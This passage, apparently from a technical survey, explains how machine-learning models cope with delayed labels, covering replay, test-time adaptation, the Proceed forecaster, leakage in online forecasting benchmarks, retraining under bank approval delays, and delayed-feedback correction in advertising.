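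Csaba and colleagues then allotted the same amount of computation to the baseline and to 12 methods that use the unlabelled images. They measured computation in backward passes, the part of training that computes gradients. Pseudo-labelling and self-supervised training need two backward passes per update, so the baseline could make twice as many updates. For test-time adaptation, they copied the model just before each prediction, adapted the copy once, and kept the original for further training on true labels.

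None of the 12 methods beat the baseline consistently. The next table shows what share of the accuracy lost to the delay each approach recovered. At 100%, the model is as accurate as it would be with immediate labels, and a negative figure means that waiting for labels was better. The column for self-supervision and pseudo-labels gives the better result of the two. Csaba and colleagues propose IWMS, which is explained below.

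| Stream | Delay | IWMS | Self-supervision or pseudo-labels | Test-time adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOC | 10 | 33% | −27% | −87% |
| CLOC | 50 | 19% | −2% | −44% |
| CLOC | 100 | 16% | −7% | −36% |
| CGLM | 10 | 100% | −29% | −77% |
| CGLM | 50 | 93% | −27% | −67% |
| CGLM | 100 | 87% | −23% | −62% |
| Yearbook | 10 | 1% | little change | 4% |
| Yearbook | 50 | 0% | little change | 11% |
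| Yearbook | 100 | 0% | at most 2.3 points | 11% |

On CGLM with a delay of 10 steps, test-time adaptation made the model about 6 percentage points less accurate than the baseline, and it also did worse on FMoW. Csaba and colleagues suggest that the setting breaks two assumptions behind these methods, that the model has finished training and that the change is lasting, with plenty of new inputs. In their experiments, the model was still learning, and each step brought only 64 or 128 images from the newest distribution.

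The equal budget largely explains the result for self-supervised training. In a separate experiment on the first tenth of CLOC, Csaba and colleagues gave models trained with and without it the same number of updates. With five updates per step, accuracy was 9.6% with self-supervised training and 7.5% without it. The unlabelled images contained useful information, but extracting it took about twice the computation. A company that updates a small model once a night may not mind the extra computation, so the main result shouldn't stop it from trying self-supervised training. However, more computation didn't solve the underlying problem, as extra updates barely improved the baseline on CLOC with a delay of 100 steps.

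### Replaying labelled examples that resemble the new inputs

Importance Weighted Memory Sampling (IWMS) uses the unlabelled images only to choose which old examples to train on:

1. Predict the class of each new image.
2. Find the stored examples whose true label is that class.
3. Compare the network's features for the new image with those of each stored example, using cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers).
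4. Pick a stored example at random, with a higher chance for more similar ones.
5. Train on the chosen examples and their true labels, in place of the latest labelled batch.

The method stores the features it computed when each image first arrived, so the comparison requires almost no extra computation. It matches individual inputs, whereas DA-MSDL compares whole windows.

The main advantage of IWMS over pseudo-labels is that every training label is correct. If the model mistakes a church for a castle, IWMS replays a castle with the label "castle", which wastes an update but doesn't teach the model anything false. Errors can still distort the class proportions of the replayed examples. A model with the error rates from the start of this section predicts positive for 41% of inputs when 30% are positive, so 41% of the replayed examples would be positive. The label-shift calculation could correct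 that proportion, although Csaba and colleagues don't include it.

On CGLM, replacing the latest labelled batch with matched examples raised accuracy by 8.5 points at a delay of 10 and 9.1 points at a delay of 100. Replacing it with random examples from memory also helped significantly, so not all of the gain came from the matching. Training on the latest labelled batch was itself harmful because it pulled the model towards a distribution that had already passed. Operators can first try sampling evenly from a longer history, without giving the newest labels special priority, since this needs no new method.

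The differences between the streams fit the theory of importance weighting. Landmarks look much the same from year to year, so the memory on CGLM usually holds good matches. On CLOC, many photographs show nothing that identifies a place. A close-up of a flower may match a flower on another continent, and training on that match helps little.

In Yearbook, men's hairstyles changed abruptly around the 1970s, and the labelled memory contained few portraits in the new style. With a delay of 100 steps, about 34 years in this stream, it contained none for decades, so IWMS had no suitable examples to replay. Test-time adaptation closed only about a tenth of the gap, though this small gain suggests that the new images still contained some usable information.

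### Evaluations from 2026

Newer experiments confirm that the gains depend on the setting, and they weaken the case for IWMS as a general remedy. *DT-GOL* found that IWMS had a higher error rate than FOBOS, a classic online learner with no special way of handling delays, on eight of 12 small tabular streams with late labels. The paper attributes this to harmful transfer from adapting blindly during the delay. IWMS may also have done worse because it needs good features to find similar examples, and a table with a few hundred rows offers little data for learning them.

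In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) show how test-time adaptation performs when its assumptions hold. They tested a fully trained network on CIFAR-10 test photographs altered by 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. Each of the 75 combinations supplied 50 batches of 200 images with the same corruption. The next table gives average accuracy at three of the levels.

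| Severity | No adaptation | New batch statistics only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mildest) | 86.9% | 90.4% | 90.9% |
| 3 | 74.9% | 86.5% | 87.6% |
| 5 (most severe) | 56.5% | 79.6% | 81.4% |

Over all 75 combinations, Tent raised accuracy by an average of 13.3 points. New batch statistics alone (step 1 of the procedure, which involves no training) raised it by 12.2 points, so lowering the entropy added only about one point. EATA's results were almost identical to those with new statistics alone, probably because its filter removed most of the inputs that could have changed the model.

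Each method did harm in six or seven of the 75 combinations. Nearly all of these were mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, where the original network was already at least 90% accurate. An operator could therefore limit adaptation to periods when the estimated accuracy has fallen. That estimate should come from an unadapted copy of the model. Tent raises confidence whether or not the predictions are right, so the adapted model's probabilities would probably overstate its accuracy.

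The evidence on long streams conflicts. Guha Majumdar and Saha ran Tent through 256 batches of changing corruptions without resetting it and saw no collapse. *Source-Free Controlled Adaptation of Teachers for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) maintains that entropy-based methods can't handle continual change, and in the earlier experiment by Lee and colleagues, continually updating every layer ruined the model's accuracy. The number of parameters that change may explain much of the difference, since Tent adjusts only γ and β. A run of 256 batches is also short for a model used for months, so regularly resetting the model to its original parameters is a sensible precaution.

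Time limits change the ranking of methods again. In *Tempora*, Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) tested nine methods on corrupted ImageNet photographs under hard deadlines, penalties for slow answers and limited computing budgets. CMF, usually the most accurate method without time limits, was beaten in 211 of 240 timed evaluations, and no other method was consistently best. When inputs arrive at a fixed rate and a slow method can process only half of them, it has to be twice as accurate on those to match an unadapted model. Csaba and colleagues likewise found that extra computation has to bring enough benefit to justify it. Speed matters for payments that need an answer in milliseconds, but hardly at all for loan applications that a bank decides overnight.

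*DT-GOL* also gives a more favourable result for pseudo-labels. It keeps one model that trains only on true labels. At each step, it makes a temporary copy of this model, trains the copy on soft pseudo-labels for the pending inputs, averages their predictions and discards the copy. Over ten real datasets, removing the pseudo-labels lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on average, and using a single model for both kinds of label lowered it by 3.8 points. Discarding the copy prevents errors from wrong pseudo-labels from accumulating, much as *SEED* keeps unreliable labels out of its replay buffer.

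The benefit just after a sudden change is less clear. On an artificial stream, *DT-GOL* averaged 63.9% accuracy between the change and the first new labels, the same as OVFM, which models the distribution of the features and doesn't use pseudo-labels. However, *DT-GOL*'s largest fall in accuracy was 12.7 points, compared with 21.3 for OVFM. An operator can try pseudo-labels at little risk with the same arrangement, by storing the predictions of both the main model and the copy and comparing them when the true labels arrive. If the copy has not been more accurate over several past shifts, there is no reason to let it influence live predictions.

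## Predicting how a forecasting model should change across the delay

Pseudo-labels stand in for outcomes not yet observed. A forecasting model needs them less, because the values it predicts soon appear among its inputs. A model that forecasts electricity demand for the next 24 hours receives the first of those values after an hour, though it must wait a day for all of them. Zhao and Shen (2025), in *Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting*, use the newest inputs to predict how the model's weights should change during that wait. Their method, Proceed, beats ordinary fine-tuning in most tests, usually by a modest margin.

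### The newest complete example is H steps old

Write v_t for the values observed at time t. A forecaster reads the last L of them and predicts the next H:

X_t = (v_{t−L+1}, …, v_t) and Y_t = (v_{t+1}, …, v_{t+H})

Y_t is complete only at time t + H, where H is called the horizon, so the label delay τ is at least H. At time t, the newest complete training pair is (X_{t−H}, Y_{t−H}). For example, with hourly data and a horizon of 3, a forecast made at hour 5 covers hours 6, 7 and 8, and the newest forecast with complete labels then is the one made at hour 2. With a horizon of 96, the newest forecast with complete labels is four days old.

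That pair includes recent data, up to v_t, but it shows what followed time t − H, and the model has to predict what follows time t. Forecasts made after t − H are only partly observed. The one made at t − 1 has one known value and the one made at t − 2 has two. The known values are always the closest to the time of the forecast, and they are usually the easiest to predict.

### Scores that used the future

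Early online methods ignored this wait. *Learning Fast and Slow for Online Time Series Forecasting* (Pham, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the FSNet network and assumed that the true values arrive after each round. *OneNet* (2023) used the same setting, but acknowledges in its appendix that the true values may not be available until H rounds later.

*Fast and Slow Streams for Online Time Series Forecasting Without Information Leakage* (Lau, Shao and Yeung, 2025) illustrates the problem with a horizon of four. At time 10, the model reads the values from times 3 to 7 and predicts times 8 to 11, three of which have already happened. At time 11, it trains on the true values for times 8 to 11. Its next forecast covers times 9 to 12, so it has already trained on three of the four values it will be scored on. With a horizon of 48, it would have trained on 47 of them.

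Zhao and Shen measured the effect of the delay by updating FSNet, OneNet and PatchTST, a widely used transformer model for forecasting, with one gradient step before every forecast. The realistic version trained on (X_{t−H}, Y_{t−H}), and the impossible version on (X_{t−1}, Y_{t−1}). The experiments used five public datasets: ETTh2 and ETTm1 (readings from electricity transformers, hourly and every 15 minutes), Weather, ECL (the electricity use of 321 customers) and Traffic (862 road sensors). The next table gives the mean squared error for two of these datasets with a horizon of 24.

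| Model | ETTh2, impossible feedback | ETTh2, realistic | Traffic, impossible feedback | Traffic, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSNet | 0.687 | 3.079 | 0.362 | 0.458 |
| OneNet | 0.532 | 2.965 | 0.364 | 0.462 |
| PatchTST | 1.664 | 2.092 | 0.358 | 0.376 |

Zhao and Shen report that realistic feedback raised squared error by 107% on average across all datasets and horizons. The 45 increases they list range from 1% to 794%, with a median of 59%. The plain average of these increases is about 180%, so the 107% must have been averaged another way. Absolute errors rose much less. For FSNet on ETTh2 with a horizon of 24, squared error rose by 348% and absolute error by 51%, which suggests that a few very large misses account for much of the difference.

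Zhao and Shen attribute the gap to drift between the old pair and the current one, but some of it must come from overlap between the two targets. Y_{t−1} and Y_t share all but one of their values, so with a horizon of 24 the impossible update trains the model on 23 of the 24 values it is about to predict. The test therefore shows how misleading the earlier scores were, but it overstates the harm from drift during the delay.

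The leak also changed which method looked best. OneNet did best with impossible feedback, but with realistic feedback it was the worst of the three on ETTm1 and Traffic. Papers still report leaky figures. For example, *Online Time Series Forecasting with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) lists OneNet at 0.532 on ETTh2 and a version of Proceed at 2.908, which makes OneNet look five times better. But the OneNet figure matches Zhao and Shen's result with impossible feedback, while the Proceed figure matches their result with realistic feedback. With realistic feedback, OneNet scores 2.965, slightly worse than Proceed.

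Online updates that appear to improve forecasts can make them worse when evaluated with correct timing. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Act Now*, independently noticed the leak and found that online updates could reduce accuracy once they removed it. In *Continuous Evolution Pool* (2025), FSNet had an error of 3.486 on exchange rates with delayed feedback, compared with 0.542 for the plain convolutional network (TCN) it is built on.

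### How Proceed adjusts the weights

The older methods use past errors differently. FSNet turns recent gradients into adjustments for each layer and keeps a memory of adjustments that worked for recurring patterns. OneNet combines two forecasters and shifts weight between them according to their errors. SOLID fine-tunes on past examples whose inputs resemble the current ones. With realistic label delays, all three learn only from complete input-target pairs that are at least H steps old.

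Proceed adds a correction for the time since the newest pair. At each time t, it does the following:

1. Fine-tune the forecaster with one gradient step on (X_{t−H}, Y_{t−H}), and store the resulting weights θ.
2. Encode that pair as a short list of numbers, c_{t−H}, and the current input X_t as another, c_t.
3. Subtract the two to estimate the change: δ = c_t − c_{t−H}.
4. Feed δ to a small network, the adaptation generator, which returns scaling factors for every layer of the forecaster.
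5. Scale the weights and predict Y_t.
6. Restore θ before the next step.

Each encoder is a small neural network that processes every series separately and then averages the results. The first takes the inputs and their outcomes, while the second takes only inputs, because their outcomes don't exist yet. If the lookback window is at least twice the horizon H, it contains at least two earlier stretches of length H, and the second encoder can learn to extrapolate from them.

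A distance such as the maximum mean discrepancy measures how far the data have moved, and DA-MSDL grades its updates by that alone. The list δ also records the direction of the change, so a move towards higher demand and an equal move towards lower demand can lead to different adjustments.

For a layer with weight matrix θ, the factors and the adjusted weights are

(α, β) = 1 + W₂ᵀ s(W₁ᵀ δ + b)

θ̂_ij = α_i β_j θ_ij

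where s is the sigmoid function, W₁, W₂ and b are learned parameters, α has one factor for each input of the layer, and β has one for each output. A weight of 0.50 with factors of 1.2 and 0.9 becomes 0.54. W₂ starts at zero, so every factor starts at 1 and the generator initially changes nothing.

The factors keep the generator small, because a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights but needs only 1,024 factors. Zhao and Shen calculate that a direct map from 100 numbers to a million weights would need 100 million parameters and would easily overfit. However, Proceed can only strengthen or weaken whole rows and columns of a layer, not change each weight independently.

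Step 6 keeps a bad adjustment from affecting more than one forecast, much as *DT-GOL* does by discarding its temporary copy. But the fine-tuning in step 1 carries over, so errors from noisy pairs can still build up.

The actual program also applies an adjustment in step 1, before it computes the error, and then updates only the forecaster. It does this because Zhao and Shen train the forecaster and the generator together, so the forecaster may lose some of its skill when used alone. An operator who wants to switch Proceed off should probably keep a separately trained forecaster.

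### Training on shuffled history

Zhao and Shen train the generator to match adjustments to changes using historical data, where every outcome is known. They shuffle the examples so that consecutive batches come from different times. For each example, the program estimates the change from the previous batch, scales the forecaster's weights and computes the forecast error. It then updates the forecaster, encoders and generator together to reduce that error. Shuffling creates many artificial changes, since 1,000 examples can form 999,000 ordered pairs. The encoders and generator stay fixed once the model is in use.

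This assumes that future changes resemble past ones, even if the conditions are new. A growing city's electricity demand may reach levels absent from the training data but still fall from Friday to Saturday much as it did before. In two-dimensional plots of the encodings for ETTm1, many of the later conditions lay outside the historical range, but far fewer of the changes did. These plots are only weak evidence because they compress many dimensions into two.

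A direct comparison gives better support. When Zhao and Shen gave the generator only c_t instead of the difference, the average error rose by 6.5% for PatchTST and by 1.2% for iTransformer, another transformer. Removing the generator raised PatchTST's error by only 4.9%, so for that model, a generator that responded to conditions rather than to changes in them was worse than none.

The assumption fails if a change is unlike anything in the history, as in the first weeks of a pandemic. Proceed also can't anticipate a change that starts after time t if X_t contains no sign of it. Zhao and Shen prove that the adjusted model can have a lower error, but their proof assumes that the generator moves the weights closer to the best ones, which is the point in doubt.

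### Gains over plain fine-tuning

Zhao and Shen trained each model on the first 20% of the data, used the next 5% for validation and tested on the remaining 75%, with three random seeds. All methods in the next table received realistic feedback. SOLID++ is a version of SOLID that keeps fine-tuning all the weights.

| Model, dataset and horizon | No updates | Plain fine-tuning | OneNet | SOLID++ | Proceed |
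|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST, ETTh2, 24 | 2.880 | 2.092 | 2.717 | 2.648 | 1.735 |
| PatchTST, ETTh2, 96 | 6.178 | 5.770 | 6.044 | 6.148 | 5.555 |
| PatchTST, Weather, 96 | 1.311 | 1.261 | 1.319 | 1.262 | 1.261 |
| iTransformer, Weather, 24 | 0.942 | 0.869 | 0.803 | 0.875 | 0.742 |
| TCN, ETTh2, 24 | 3.156 | 3.223 | 2.965 | 3.231 | 2.908 |
| TCN, ECL, 24 | 57.782 | 6.315 | 9.757 | 5.991 | 5.907 |

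In the first row, plain fine-tuning lowers the error by 27%, and Proceed lowers it by another 17%. On Weather with a horizon of 96, Proceed does not improve on plain fine-tuning. For the TCN on ETTh2, at all three horizons, plain fine-tuning has 2% to 6% higher error than no update, so learning from the newest complete pair can increase error even when the labels are correct. Proceed has lower error than no update in all three cases.

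Compared with models that received no updates, Proceed lowered the average error by 42.3% for the TCN, 10.3% for PatchTST and 12.9% for iTransformer. Much of the TCN's improvement comes from cases like the last row, where the frozen model was useless and almost any update would have helped. Plain fine-tuning is a better baseline for measuring Proceed's own contribution, and its average error was 4.9% higher than Proceed's for PatchTST and 7.3% higher for iTransformer.

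With PatchTST, Proceed's advantage over plain fine-tuning shrank on all five datasets as the horizon, and therefore the label delay, grew longer. On ETTh2, the advantage was 17% at a horizon of 24, 9% at 48 and 4% at 96. It probably shrank because current inputs are less informative about the more distant future.

Zhao and Shen also tried training on the partly observed forecasts. This improved the results only slightly, and each update needed more computing time or memory as the horizon grew, up to 96 times as much.

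### Reruns and successors

Hong, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Multi-period Experts for Online Time Series Forecasting*, reran several of these methods without leakage. For PatchTST on ETTh2 at a horizon of 24, the error was 2.062 with plain fine-tuning and 1.711 with Proceed, close to the original figures. For iTransformer on the same data, Proceed was worse than plain fine-tuning at every horizon (6.182 against 5.408 at a horizon of 96), whereas Zhao and Shen had found it better at every horizon.

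Proceed had a lower error than plain fine-tuning in 35 of the rerun's 45 cases, which covered three networks, five datasets and three horizons. Six of the ten exceptions were on ETTh2. Part of the disagreement with the original study comes from the baseline. On ETTh2 at a horizon of 24, plain fine-tuning of iTransformer had an error of 1.934 in the rerun, compared with 2.637 in the original, so Proceed had less room to improve on it.

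Hong and colleagues criticise Proceed for relying too much on recent data. On the Traffic data, they compared it with a linear regression fitted to just four examples taken a week apart. Proceed was generally effective, but the regression sometimes did better when traffic switched to another familiar pattern. For example, the change from Friday to Saturday resembles the same change a week earlier more than it resembles the change from Thursday to Friday.

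An alternative, DynaME, finds the strongest cycles in recent data, such as a day or a week. For each cycle, it fits a small regression to examples from one, two or more cycles ago, and a network weights the regressions. When recent errors jump, DynaME shifts weight back to the general forecaster. It beat Proceed in all 45 cases. However, it computes those errors only from forecasts whose whole horizon has been observed, so it can respond to a sudden change only after the horizon has passed.

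Lau and colleagues use the partly observed forecasts instead. Their method, DSOF, replays recent complete pairs and also trains a small correcting network on pseudo-labels. Each pseudo-label combines the value that has just arrived with the main model's own forecast for the remaining H − 1 steps, and later steps are given less weight. With PatchTST on ETTh2 at a horizon of 24, DSOF had an error of 1.925, compared with 2.759 for ordinary updates with delayed feedback. The error was lower without the correcting network, at 1.838, so the gain in this case came from another part of the method, most likely the replay.

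Liang and colleagues also fill the gaps with forecasts, assuming that a forecast from newer inputs is better than an older one for the same hour. Zhao and Shen object that the model producing these pseudo-labels is subject to the same drift. The rerun provides some evidence for their objection. With PatchTST on ECL at a horizon of 24, DSOF's error was 6.363, compared with 4.225 for plain fine-tuning.

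In *Online Time Series Prediction Using Feature Adjustment*, Huang, Du and colleagues (2025) correct the model's internal features instead of its weights. Like Proceed, their method combines current inputs with older feedback, in this case past gradients. They report lower errors than earlier online methods on several datasets.

### Small adapters around a frozen forecaster

Another group of methods leaves the forecaster unchanged and trains a small adapter around it. The usual form is

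adapted forecast = frozen forecast + correction

as in *Correction-space Cross-variate Interaction for Test-time Adaptation in Time Series Forecasting* (2026), which updates the adapter only once the true values have arrived. Researchers call this test-time adaptation, but unlike Tent and similar methods, it learns from true outcomes. *Towards Principled Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) credits TAFAS with introducing the approach. TAFAS trains adapters on the forecaster's input and output, using both complete and partly observed forecasts. PETSA, from *Accurate Parameter-Efficient Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting* (2025), does the same with fewer parameters. COSA adapts only the output, and DynaTTA varies the strength of its updates with the size of the measured shift.

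Fentazi, Ameur and Ksentini (2026) audited all four in *Training on the Future*. They ran the published code with a horizon of H = 24 steps and withheld each set of labels for d steps, where d was H, 2H or 4H. The longer delays represent the time that metering and checking add in practice. The next table gives the squared error at d = H. The last two rows are simple linear correctors they added for comparison.

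| Method | ETTm1 | ETTh2 | Weather | Electricity | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last value | 1.801 | 1.120 | 1.043 | 71.836 | 2.574 |
| Repeat the last cycle | 0.963 | 1.484 | 1.768 | 6.456 | 0.783 |
| Frozen PatchTST | 1.524 | 1.373 | 0.655 | 4.755 | 0.413 |
| TAFAS | 1.403 | 1.386 | 0.656 | 4.807 | 0.412 |
| COSA | 1.024 | 1.734 | 0.648 | 5.525 | 0.412 |
| PETSA | 1.502 | 1.441 | 0.787 | 6.622 | 0.460 |
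| DynaTTA | 0.617 | 1.488 | 0.697 | 5.456 | not run |
| ELF-mix | 0.562 | 1.065 | 0.610 | not run | not run |
| RLS-Bank | 0.661 | 1.508 | 0.624 | 4.758 | 0.410 |

On ETTm1, all four published methods improved on the frozen model, but repeating the last cycle still beat three of them. On the other four datasets, the largest statistically significant gain at any delay was 0.5%, for TAFAS on Traffic, and TAFAS did worse than the frozen model there when labels arrived later. At least one published method was significantly worse than the frozen model on each of these four datasets.

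Longer delays worsened the results on ETTh2. At d = 4H, COSA's error was 0.72 to 0.80 higher than the frozen model's. RLS-Bank, the auditors' own method, was also clearly harmful, but ELF-mix was not. ELF-mix combines the frozen model with a linear forecaster that it keeps refitting, and gives less weight to whichever has had the larger errors. As the linear forecaster got worse, ELF-mix shifted weight back to the frozen model. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) also reports that errors grew with the label delay, although its method immediately used the current inputs to detect shifts.

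Late feedback also makes it risky to pick whichever model has done best recently. RLS-Bank runs six linear correctors that forget old data at different speeds, and takes the median of their forecasts and the frozen model's. In tests with a simple linear forecaster, Fentazi and colleagues instead used the corrector with the lowest past error, and the error rose from 1.17 to 2.75 on ETTh2 and from 0.80 to 10.52 on Weather. A corrector that had started to fail could keep being selected until all the outcomes for its bad forecasts had arrived.

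Using partly observed forecasts didn't reliably help either. When an extra delay of one horizon prevented COSA from using them, its error on ETTm1 fell from 1.024 to 0.901.

The choice of datasets may explain some of the missing gains. *Black-Mamba* (2026) found material concept drift in only two of its real forecasting benchmarks, exchange rates and Traffic. Adaptation hardly changed the results on the real data but strongly improved them on artificial streams with built-in drift. An operator whose data rarely change can therefore expect little benefit from any of these methods.

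The quality of the original training mattered more than adaptation. In the audit, the same PatchTST architecture without updates scored 6.80 on ETTh2 with one training recipe and 1.37 with another. The score of 1.37 is lower than every Proceed result on that dataset at the same horizon, and repeating the last value scored 1.12. The audit did not test Proceed, and the studies split and scale the data differently, so these scores are not strictly comparable. But the main comparisons by Zhao and Shen and by Hong and colleagues leave out the repeated-value forecast, so they can't show whether Proceed would beat it.

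An operator can test whether predicting the model's changes improves forecasts on a particular stream by replaying past data and releasing each label only when it would have arrived, including any time for metering and checks. The comparison should include a well-trained frozen model and forecasts that repeat the last value or the last cycle.

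## Retraining and releasing models when labels and approvals are slow

A forecasting model can learn from a label as soon as it arrives, but banks and hospitals usually have to train a new model, test it, document it and get it approved before they can use it. The old model keeps making predictions in the meantime. This deployment delay adds to the label delay and limits how much an early alarm can help.

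### Adding the approval time

Suppose labels arrive after 10 days and approval takes 28. A model trained today can learn only from inputs at least 10 days old. When it goes live in 28 days, its newest training example will be 38 days old. If a successor replaces it 28 days later, that example will be 66 days old by then.

With a label delay of τ days, a deployment delay of D days and p days between releases, the age of the newest example rises from τ + D to τ + D + p while the model is in use. The average is

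τ + D + p/2

or 52 days in the example. Releasing a new model every day would lower the average only to 38.5 days, and reviewers would have 28 candidates on their desks at any time. Halving the approval time would lower it to 38 days without any extra retraining.

Detecting a shift earlier may not get the new model released sooner. Suppose the data change at the start of day 1, the model makes 300 predictions a day, and its developers want 3,000 labelled examples from the new conditions. The last of those labels arrives on day 20, so the new model goes live on day 48. A test on the inputs might raise the alarm on day 1, while an error-based detector that needs 600 labels would raise it on day 12. Both alarms come before the training data are complete, so the release date is the same.

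If the developers retrain on day 1 instead, the retrained model goes live on day 29, but its training data contain nothing from the new conditions. The early alarm is useful only if someone uses the extra days, for example to buy labels, book reviewers or have people check uncertain predictions. By day 48 the old model has made 14,400 predictions under the new conditions. If its error rate rose from 10% to 20%, it has made about 1,440 more mistakes than it would have at the old rate.

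### Both delays at a bank

In *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*, Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues measured the harm from these delays at BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg. The paper is undated, but it cites work from February 2023 and probably appeared in 2024.

The bank uses a model to accept or refuse each transaction based on the client's recent ones. The bank typically waits 10 days for labels and 28 days for a new model to pass its checks. Its security policies also forbid models that learn from live data without manual checks.

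The data cover 1,093,587 transactions over 5.6 years, or about 535 a day. Simonetto and colleagues didn't have access to the production model, so they built a similar one, a random forest of 100 decision trees. They trained it on the first 400,000 transactions, tested it on the rest, and scored it by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between predicted and true labels coded as 0 and 1. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0. At this bank, a difference of 0.01 corresponds to about 3,000 transactions.

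Without retraining, the score was 0.56 on the first 20,000 test transactions and 0.54 on the last 20,000, and it ranged from 0.52 to 0.61 in between. Because the score rose as well as fell, it is hard to tell when to retrain just by looking at it.

One study compared keeping the original model with 16 ways of scheduling its replacement. One was periodic retraining, at intervals from 5,000 to 400,000 transactions. The other 15 used drift detectors: three monitored the inputs, ten the model's errors, and two its uncertainty or estimated accuracy.

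The best score was 0.5909 without delays and 0.5871 with them, a difference of 0.0038 that corresponds to roughly 1,100 transactions. Simonetto and colleagues also calculate that ignoring the delays overstates the benefit of retraining by up to 39.86%. This percentage is large because retraining adds little to the score. If the original model scores about 0.578, for instance, the best schedule appears to add 0.013 when delays are ignored but adds only 0.0095 when they are included.

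Other choices mattered more than the delays, as the next table shows.

| Change | MCC before | MCC after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tune the model's settings once, before deployment (no delays) | 0.5678 | 0.5887 | 0.0209 |
| Train on the newest 400,000 transactions, not the newest 50,000 (with delays) | 0.5723 | 0.5857 | 0.0134 |
| Retrain every 20,000 transactions, not every 400,000 (no delays) | 0.5842 | 0.5887 | 0.0045 |
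| Remove both delays (best schedule in each case) | 0.5871 | 0.5909 | 0.0038 |

The second row helps explain why the delays did so little damage. The best training window held about two years of transactions, and the 38 most recent days make up only 5% of that, so the model can't depend heavily on them. Training on all available data did slightly worse than training on two years, so very old transactions were no longer helpful.

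### What the detectors contributed

With the delays in place, HDDM-W, an error-based detector that gives more weight to recent errors, produced the best schedule. It retrained the model 32 times and scored higher than the best periodic schedule, which retrained it 136 times. At a bank where every release needs manual checks, this means far fewer checks. Periodic retraining worked best with seven retrainings or fewer, and neither approach had a clear advantage between seven and 22.

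The result is weaker evidence for drift detection than it seems. After an error-based alarm, the detector pauses until the new model is in use, which takes 38 days or about 20,000 transactions. It can therefore trigger at most about 34 retrainings over the test period. HDDM-W triggered 32, each almost as soon as the previous model was in use, so it behaved much like retraining on a schedule of about every 40 days.

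HDDM-W's lead in accuracy was also small. The seven periodic schedules averaged 0.5857 with the delays, so HDDM-W led the best of them by at most 0.0014. Simonetto and colleagues tried at least 17 settings of HDDM-W and compared the best results on the test data, which favours the method with more settings.

Detectors that monitor the inputs did poorly at this bank. Of these, only one based on the divergence between distributions ever gave the best accuracy for a given number of retrainings, and only with two of its settings. A per-feature statistical test and a method based on principal components never did. The experiment's rules gave these detectors no advantage for speed, because every new model was trained with the labels up to the alarm and went live 38 days after it, whatever triggered the retraining.

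The best settings also depended on the approval time. Of the 17 HDDM-W settings that gave the best accuracy for their number of retrainings, 16 remained among the best when approval took twice as long, but only one did when it took half as long. A bank that speeds up its approvals should therefore retune its detector.

Retraining does not always help. Simonetto and colleagues repeated the experiment on Electricity, a public dataset of 45,312 half-hourly records used to predict whether the price will rise or fall. With the same delays of 10 and 28 days, no retraining schedule beat keeping the original model. With delays of one day for labels and nine for approval, error-based detectors did best if they retrained the model at least 12 times. With fewer retrainings, keeping the original model was still best.

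The likely reason is that electricity prices follow recent conditions closely, so a model fitted to last month's market has no advantage over one fitted to last year's. The long delays are artificial here, because prices become known within a day. But before paying for a retraining programme, an operator can run the same test by replaying its own past data with both delays in place.

### Training before all the outcomes are in

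We have assumed until now that each label arrives after a fixed delay. In many applications, one outcome becomes known sooner than the other, so a model trained on the labels received so far learns the wrong frequencies for the two outcomes.

Online advertising is the best-studied case. An advertiser wants to know how likely a click is to lead to a purchase. The system can record a purchase, but it has no event to record when a customer never buys. *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014), an early paper on the problem, puts the delay between click and purchase at up to a month. It also gave the field its first widely used correction, described below.

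In a public dataset from the advertising company Criteo, 58.7% of purchases came on the first day and the rest were spread evenly over the following weeks, according to *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022). Suppose 1,000 clicks will eventually lead to 100 purchases. After one day, the system has recorded 59. If it treats the remaining 941 clicks as failures, the model learns a purchase rate of 5.9% instead of 10%.

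Purchase delays vary between advertisers, so multiplying every prediction by the same factor doesn't correct for them. Suppose 10% of clicks lead to a purchase for both a grocer and a travel agent, but 90% of the grocer's purchases happen on the first day and only 30% of the travel agent's do. A model trained on first-day labels learns rates of 9% and 3%, and the system shows too few of the travel agent's advertisements. Fraud labels can have the same bias, since a fraudulent payment looks legitimate until someone reports it.

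Waiting until every outcome is final removes the bias but makes the model stale, which matters more when the data change quickly. In *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction*, Ktena, Myana and colleagues (2019) found that delaying updates by even five minutes could be very damaging at Twitter, where new campaigns start all the time. At the Luxembourg bank, waiting 38 days did very little harm.

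### Correcting the labels by weighting

Ktena and colleagues train the model on every advertisement immediately. They first add each one to the training data as a failure, then add it again as a success if the user responds later. With 1,000 clicks and 100 purchases, the data contain 1,000 failures and 100 successes, so the apparent purchase rate is 100/1,100, or 9.1%.

Importance weighting corrects this, as it does for covariate shift. Each weight is still the true frequency of an example divided by its frequency in the training data, but it now depends on the label as well as the input. Up to a common factor, each success has weight 1 and each failure has weight 1 − p(x), where p(x) is the true purchase rate for that kind of click. The 1,000 failures then count as 900, so the rate is 100/(100 + 900), or 10%.

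Because p(x) is what the model is being trained to predict, the program uses the model's current estimate in its place. If that estimate is 5%, the failures count as 950 and the new estimate is 9.5%. The next estimate is then 9.95%, so the error shrinks quickly. In live tests, the corrected models raised revenue per thousand requests by 55% over a model trained on the uncorrected labels.

This correction works when late purchases from old clicks make up for the missing purchases from new ones, so a jump in traffic makes the estimate too low. Suppose clicks double overnight from 1,000 to 2,000 a day, and the purchase rate stays at 10%. On the first day the system records 117 purchases from new clicks and 41 from old ones. The corrected estimate is 158/2,000, or 7.9%, and an operator could easily mistake the fall for concept drift.

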